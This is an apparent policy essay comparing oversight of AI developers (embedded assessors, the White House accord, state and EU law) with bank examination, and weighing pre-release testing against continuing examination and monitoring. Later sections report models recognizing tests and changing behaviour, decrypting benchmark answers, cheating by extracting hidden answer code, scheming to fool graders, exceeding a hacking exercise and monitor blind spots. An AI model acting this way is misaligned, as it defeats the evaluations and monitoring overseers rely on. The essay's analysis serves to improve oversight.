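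Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Employees may be reluctant to report a problem if their employer knows they are talking to Apollo. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, presents OpenAI's recent firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous.

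*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions of Transluce's assessment. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will see a handful of models, some internal tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It can ask for more, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

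Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. The public would learn nothing from this assessment about a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee.

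Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may be very useful to OpenAI, but a company that wants an independent verdict should not rely on an assessor whose main audience is the company's own staff.

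### Whether the access matches the promises

Many researchers think OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says the assessors' access is very narrow and only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can "help you find your blind spots."

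Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI started them voluntarily, but argues that they do not meet the pledge.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on embedded assessments, described the assessors' access as deep and said it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI said that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

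Developers have good reasons to place some limits on outside assessors. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that assessors working on site may see trade secrets by accident and that a report can expose a company to lawsuits. Employees also have to interrupt other work to help. The paper suggests vetting assessors, keeping them away from unrelated projects, controlling what they take off site, and making them wait before joining a competitor. OpenAI's protocols include a section on such cooling-off periods.

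A company could let assessors search the Slack messages of the teams they are assessing, on a company computer, with customer data and personal matters excluded. These measures weaken the case for a total ban on assessors reading Slack. Bank examiners routinely read confidential documents under legal duties of secrecy. A private evaluator may also work for a competitor, so a developer has more reason to be careful than a bank does, but it could write similar duties into the contract.

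Other companies have published less. In November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its development of new models, which led to calls for regulation. The report shows that outsiders can still produce uncomfortable findings about Anthropic, but not that the company has set up the permanent arrangement Amodei promised, with desks, badges and continuing access. The public record for Musk and Nadella consists mainly of their statements of support.

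Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programs "may not amount to much" without access, resources and influence on real decisions. Of these, the published terms cover access the most and influence the least. None of them requires OpenAI to stop a training run or change a model if an assessor finds a serious problem.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord whose steps include internal risk reviews and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which has merged with xAI. Microsoft did not sign, although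 Nadella supports embedded assessments.

The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The White House published deadlines on December 3, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
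| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These steps resemble the structure that bank supervisors expect, with an internal team, an outside check and a board that hears about both. But a company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is only to "aim" for a board meeting. And if each company writes its own minimum standards, an auditor could confirm that the company follows them without judging whether they are strict enough.

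The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. Starting early could still be useful if the auditors comment on the drafts, but they would later be auditing standards they had helped to write.

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. But Apollo and METR are investigating particular questions about models, which is different from checking a company's compliance with a standard. A developer could benefit from both, as a bank does from a specialist review of its trading models and an audit of its accounts.

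### Legal duties in Illinois, California and the European Union

Illinois SB 315 (2026) requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's section on frontier AI. Charnock and colleagues listed it among regulatory requirements in September. The section on frontier AI also requires developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The audit therefore mainly tests whether a developer does what the law and its own framework require, so the auditor has less to check if the developer commits to little in its framework.

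California's SB 53 (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

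This resembles a bank supervisor's off-site work, because the state reads what the company sends in. The developer carries out the assessment and writes the summary, and the law gives the office no examiners to check either. The law does cover models that a developer uses only internally, while OpenAI's agreement with Transluce keeps those models out of the public report. But the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so neither arrangement informs the public about these models.

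The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, began to apply in August 2025. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date the European Commission could start enforcing them through its AI Office. The office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if a model may pose a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer, including for refusing access, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

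Under a voluntary code of practice, developers that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. Internal use is again the weak point. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it is doubtful how far the office could examine a prototype that a US company uses only for its own research.

### How these arrangements compare with a bank examination

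| Arrangement | Legal right of entry | Who chooses the scope | Who pays | Power to compel correction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC bank examination | Yes, with access to all the bank's affairs | The examiners | Banks, through assessments | Yes, from findings up to legal orders | Normally secret |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | No | OpenAI | METR took no payment; OpenAI gave free model access | None | Detailed report, after redaction |
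| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Transluce and OpenAI, which decides on access | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing | None, but it can go to a board committee | Report on released models only, after redaction |
| White House accord | No | The deadlines leave it open | Each company hires its auditor | None | The deadlines require none |
| Illinois SB 315 | An audit by a private firm, not entry by officials | The law, through its list of duties | The developer | None for the auditor | The developer publishes its framework |
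| California SB 53 | No | The law sets the subject; the developer does the assessment | The developer | Penalties for violations | Summaries stay confidential |
| EU AI Office | Access to the model, but no general right to enter offices | The office | Public funds | Yes, including withdrawal of a model, and fines | Confidentiality rules protect what it obtains |

Only the EU AI Office has powers close to a bank examiner's, and its access is mainly to the model. The embedded assessors see more of a company's daily work, but they are there at the company's invitation and cannot order it to do anything.

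Outside assessors put pressure on a developer mainly by telling the public what they find, so each right to redact or delay a report reduces their influence. The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models removes nearly all of that influence for those models, leaving only what Transluce has through the board committee.

The same weakness appears when a developer and its board disagree with an assessor. The dispute procedure Transluce describes ends with the committee of OpenAI's own foundation. It omits the final step in GovAI's plan, which is to tell a government body about serious problems the company has failed to fix.

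## Continuing examination compared with one-time evaluation before release

Most outside scrutiny of AI models still takes place in the weeks before release. Testers who find a fault at that stage can stop it from reaching the public, while examiners who visit after release can see how people actually use the model. The better method depends on what each can find and whether anyone can still repair the damage when a fault is found.

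### Who tests a model before release, and how

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on September 22, covers how the model responds to harmful requests and how far it could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems or automate AI research. The results influenced the release. For example, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models.

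Outside testers get much less time. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, METR had 10 business days with the model through an API, an interface that lets outside software send it requests. Anthropic let METR see the model's written reasoning and supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had the same 10 days with Opus 5.5. METR (2026) stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment.

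Terms of access for outside testers vary between companies. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol with restrictions removed, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR (2026) published. Other outside testers have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. METR, Apollo Research and CAISI all lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

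CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the executive order of June 2, 2026 added classified benchmarks administered by the National Security Agency. These benchmarks measure a model's skill at cyberattacks and help officials decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".

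A developer can then choose to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The developer and the government select these partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The public may therefore get the model even later.

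Testers have at most thirty days, and the public does not know how they use the time. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

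### Why test before release

The best reason to test a model before release is that the public has not yet been exposed to it. If a tester discovers a week before release that the model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, the developer can repair the safeguards before releasing the model. An examiner who discovers this three months after release has to find out how many people already have the instructions.

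Testers may also have more leverage at this point because the developer is waiting to release its product. Banks similarly have a reason to fix problems quickly when they are about to apply for a merger. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) treats the timing as a practical drawback, since every day spent testing the final model can delay its release. The delay gives the developer a reason to answer questions promptly, but only if it has to wait for the result, which a voluntary framework does not require.

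If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a later examination cannot replace the test before release, because the developer cannot recall files that thousands of people have copied. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still withdraw it, as Anthropic temporarily did with two models in June 2026.

Testers can also repeat a dangerous request thousands of times without endangering customers, if they seal off the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test that was not sealed off. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

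### What the test does not cover

UK AISI reported those runs in August, about two months after Anthropic released the model. In its September 1 system card, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic therefore changed its view of the risk because of evidence that emerged after the release.

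Developers also change their systems after testing them. UK AISI has suggested retesting when a developer updates a model, connects new tools, offers fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or lets the model handle longer texts. Advances elsewhere can also justify a retest if they let users get more out of the same model. A developer that follows this sensible advice is no longer relying on a one-time evaluation.

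Deployers make changes the developer may never see. Lakeshore, the hypothetical insurer, could give new instructions to a chatbot that had passed every test and let it issue payments. A test of the chatbot's answers would show little about whether it pays the right people.

The version tested sometimes differs from the one customers get. METR (2026) based its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated September 23, on an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model 47 days later.

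A test tied to public release also comes too late for a model the company already uses internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about the Hugging Face incident and adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives another reason to look inside the company, because it treats catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment as more likely to come from internal use than from customers' use.

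METR's work at Anthropic illustrates the difference access can make. In September, METR used API tests and some information from the company to assess whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. For its November report, it had much more internal information and estimated that AI was speeding up the research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

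Some failures are too rare for a test set to catch reliably. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations before release has about a 1% chance of including one of these failures. If customers then have 10 million conversations a week, about 100 failures will occur in the first week. Examiners would also struggle to find these by random sampling, but a targeted search of the logs might find them.

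Testers may struggle to measure even what they set out to measure in the most capable models. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

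### Models that recognize a test

A test is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions. It asked each model questions such as whether a user would rely on the output or an evaluator would score it.

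The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. An AUROC of 0.89 means that, given a random test and a random real interaction, the model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 89% of the time. At each of three companies, the newest model did better than the company's older ones.

These figures are best read as an upper bound for those 12 models, because the researchers explicitly asked them to look for a test, and a model might not otherwise consider that possibility. The scores also depend on the choice of conversations, since about 11% of the variation came from which model had written the answers in the real interactions. But the best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, is several releases old.

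Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that one such study found these signs in about 26% of problems from a standard coding test, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations that Claude users had agreed to share. Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough, because Anthropic noted that Mythos 5 does not always put its awareness into words.

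Anthropic reported internal signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that the model's recognition that it was being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

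To interpret test results, testers need to know how often a model recognizes a test and how it behaves when it does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests. Testers will see misbehavior in only 2% of runs, and without that information they cannot work out that the real rate is 10%.

Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test makes models behave better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports more covert harmful behavior when researchers removed models' awareness of a test, and less when they added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected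 Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Other studies find that awareness of being tested has weaker or less consistent effects on behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another study in which the effect varied in size and direction across models. Testers therefore cannot apply a standard correction. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

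Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### Apollo's case for looking at training

Apollo Research argues against testing only the final model mainly because of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo reasons that a scheming model can escape detection only if it avoids visible misbehavior while its developer is watching and nobody can understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do unwatched. A version from the middle of training might not yet meet both conditions, which would make the problem easier to see.

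Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, the training data and the developer's decisions along the way. The decisions matter because a developer that keeps removing the visible signs of a problem may end up hiding the problem. Suppose it finds a model writing about how to fool its graders, and trains the model on examples of more honest-sounding reasoning. One repair like this may be harmless, but after 20 the model may have learned to write reassuring text while still fooling its graders. A tester who sees only the final version would read the reassuring text, but an examiner with a record of the repairs would know where to look for the hidden problem.

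Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training but is very uncertain about this. It also intends to conduct these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption. If scheming never becomes visible, neither kind of review will find it, but the case for reviewing decisions does not depend on scheming. Bank examiners similarly look at how managers responded to earlier warnings. Reviewers can also work while training continues, so they need not delay a release.

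### How long a fault lasts between examinations

By the time an examiner finds a fault in a deployed system, the fault has usually had some effect. If examinations take place at intervals of *T* and a fault appears at a random moment between two of them, the next examination is roughly *T*/2 away on average.

If each examination finds the fault with probability *d*, it takes 1/*d* examinations on average to find it. The first comes after *T*/2, and the remaining 1/*d* − 1 each add a full interval. The average delay is therefore

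T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

With a 50% chance of finding the fault each time, the delay is 18 months for annual examinations and 1.5 months for monthly ones:

| Time between examinations | 90% chance of finding the fault each time | 50% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7.3 months | 18 months | 42 months |
| 3 months | 1.8 months | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 1 month | 0.6 months | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |

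The model assumes that the fault remains until an examiner finds it, that nobody else finds it first, and that each examination takes no time. It also assumes that every examination has the same, independent chance of finding the fault. This last assumption is often too optimistic, because examiners who repeat a method that cannot reveal a fault will keep missing it.

The table's figures also assume that a monthly examination is as thorough as an annual one. If a supervisor instead spreads the hours of one annual examination over 12 monthly visits, and each hour is equally likely to reveal the fault, each visit has only about a 5.6% chance of finding it. The average delay is then about 17 months, hardly better than the 18 months under annual examinations. More frequent visits therefore help much only if examiners do more work in total or use software to reduce the hours each visit takes.

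Leading models change faster than an annual cycle can follow. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), with an average gap of about two and a half months. At that rate, a developer would release about seven more versions during an 18-month delay. Even a bank's rating can become outdated within two quarters, although banks change much more slowly than these models.

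Replacing a model does not necessarily remove its faults. The new version may have the same faults, some customers may keep using the old one, and a company that ignores warnings may do so with every version. An annual examination is better suited to weaknesses in management than to faults in one version of a model.

Frequent releases also make testing before release less of a one-time event. A developer that tests every version does so about every two and a half months, more often than an annual examiner would visit. In that case, the main advantage of examination is access to real conversations and managers' decisions.

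### The limits of examination

Even monthly examinations allow a lot of harm. Suppose a chatbot starts giving 200 people a day wrong advice about their medicines. With an average delay of 1.5 months, about 9,000 people will have received it before examiners find the fault, compared with about 110,000 with a delay of 18 months.

Some harm starts and ends between examinations. A two-week incident has about a 4% chance of being under way on the day of an annual examination. Examiners could still reconstruct it afterwards from the logs but could not stop it. Charnock and colleagues argue that assessors who already have access and know a company's systems can respond faster when something goes wrong. This is a good reason to arrange access in advance, though an agent that can break into another company's systems may still act before anyone calls the assessors.

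A model may also recognize an examiner. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Transluce reported in August 2026 that models behaved differently depending on whom they seemed to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI companies' employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that such signs are no longer visible in newer models.

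Examiners can partly avoid the problem by reading conversations that took place before they arrived. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, recommends sampling a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt objects that a random sample of real interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. For example, if nobody has asked a chatbot about explosives, its logs contain no evidence of how it would answer.

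Examiners can turn a real past conversation into a test by removing its last answer and asking a new model to supply one. This makes the test more realistic, though not perfectly. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model affected how test-like a conversation seemed even after they had replaced its last nine messages.

Long stays also raise the risk of capture. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, described auditors working alongside a company's employees as "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Testers who spend 10 days using an API face less of this risk but learn much less about the company.

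### Monitoring and incident reports

Only software can respond to an AI agent within seconds. Automated monitoring uses a program, often another AI model, to check a system's activity. Some monitors review records afterwards, while others can block an action before it happens. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) states that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models.

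A monitor can be useful even if it misses many individual failures. If it has an independent 50% chance of catching each failure, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of the first five. But if the monitor has a blind spot, its chances aren't independent, and it may miss every failure of the same kind. monika_j and Hobbhahn want outside evaluators to check whether monitors cover all internal uses, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether the monitors themselves are trustworthy. Bank examiners do something similar when they test a control.

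Incident reports can warn other companies and help a supervisor decide where to send examiners. But somebody has to notice an incident before it can be reported, and OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A report also arrives after the harm has begun, so it mainly helps prevent later incidents.

### Which method suits which system

The best combination depends on how quickly a system can cause harm, whether anyone can undo it and who controls the system afterwards.

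| System | Evaluation before release or use | Continuing examination | Automated monitoring | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer's claims model | Useful for checking the model against old claims | Strong, because examiners can trace decisions in the files | Useful for spotting sudden changes | Weak, because claimants may not know that a model was involved |
| A consumer chatbot | Strong for known, severe dangers | Useful for testing monitors and checking how managers respond | Strong, because software can check every conversation | Useful for severe cases, but many failures go unnoticed |
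| A frontier model used internally | Too late if it waits for public release | Strong if examiners can enter and see internal records | Essential for stopping fast harm | Useful for warning other developers |
| An open-weight release | Essential, because nobody can recall the weights | Limited to the developer and larger deployers | Possible only where somebody runs a monitor | Can warn users but cannot remove copies |

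Late examination does the least damage at an insurer, because money can repair much of it. If Lakeshore's model wrongly rejects valid claims, an examiner who finds this a year later can still get the claimants paid. Some of them will have spent that year without a roof, so Lakeshore should also test the model before using it and monitor its decisions every week. But examiners can judge what happened to real claimants, without worrying whether the model recognized that it was being tested.

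A consumer chatbot has too many conversations for examiners to read, and some bad advice causes harm that money cannot repair, so monitoring software has to do most of the searching. Examiners can add the most by measuring what the software misses and checking whether managers act on its warnings. For known dangers such as instructions for weapons, testing before release is still the better first defense, because one successful request could cause a disaster.

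A developer can test a frontier model before using it internally, rather than waiting until release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes such a review. During internal use, software that blocks dangerous actions is the only one of the four methods fast enough to stop an agent partway through an attack. Because the developer builds the model, reviews it and operates the blocking software, outsiders need to check all three. In the United States, they can currently do so only if the company invites them.

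The case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models. Testers should assume that some users will retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The government's classified benchmarks could help, but they cover only cyberattacks. A developer could also offer the model on its own servers for a few months, let examiners study how people use it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

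Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, outside researchers can study its internal activity without the developer's permission, which they cannot do with a closed model. They may therefore find faults in the open-weight model sooner. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone stop using the old one.
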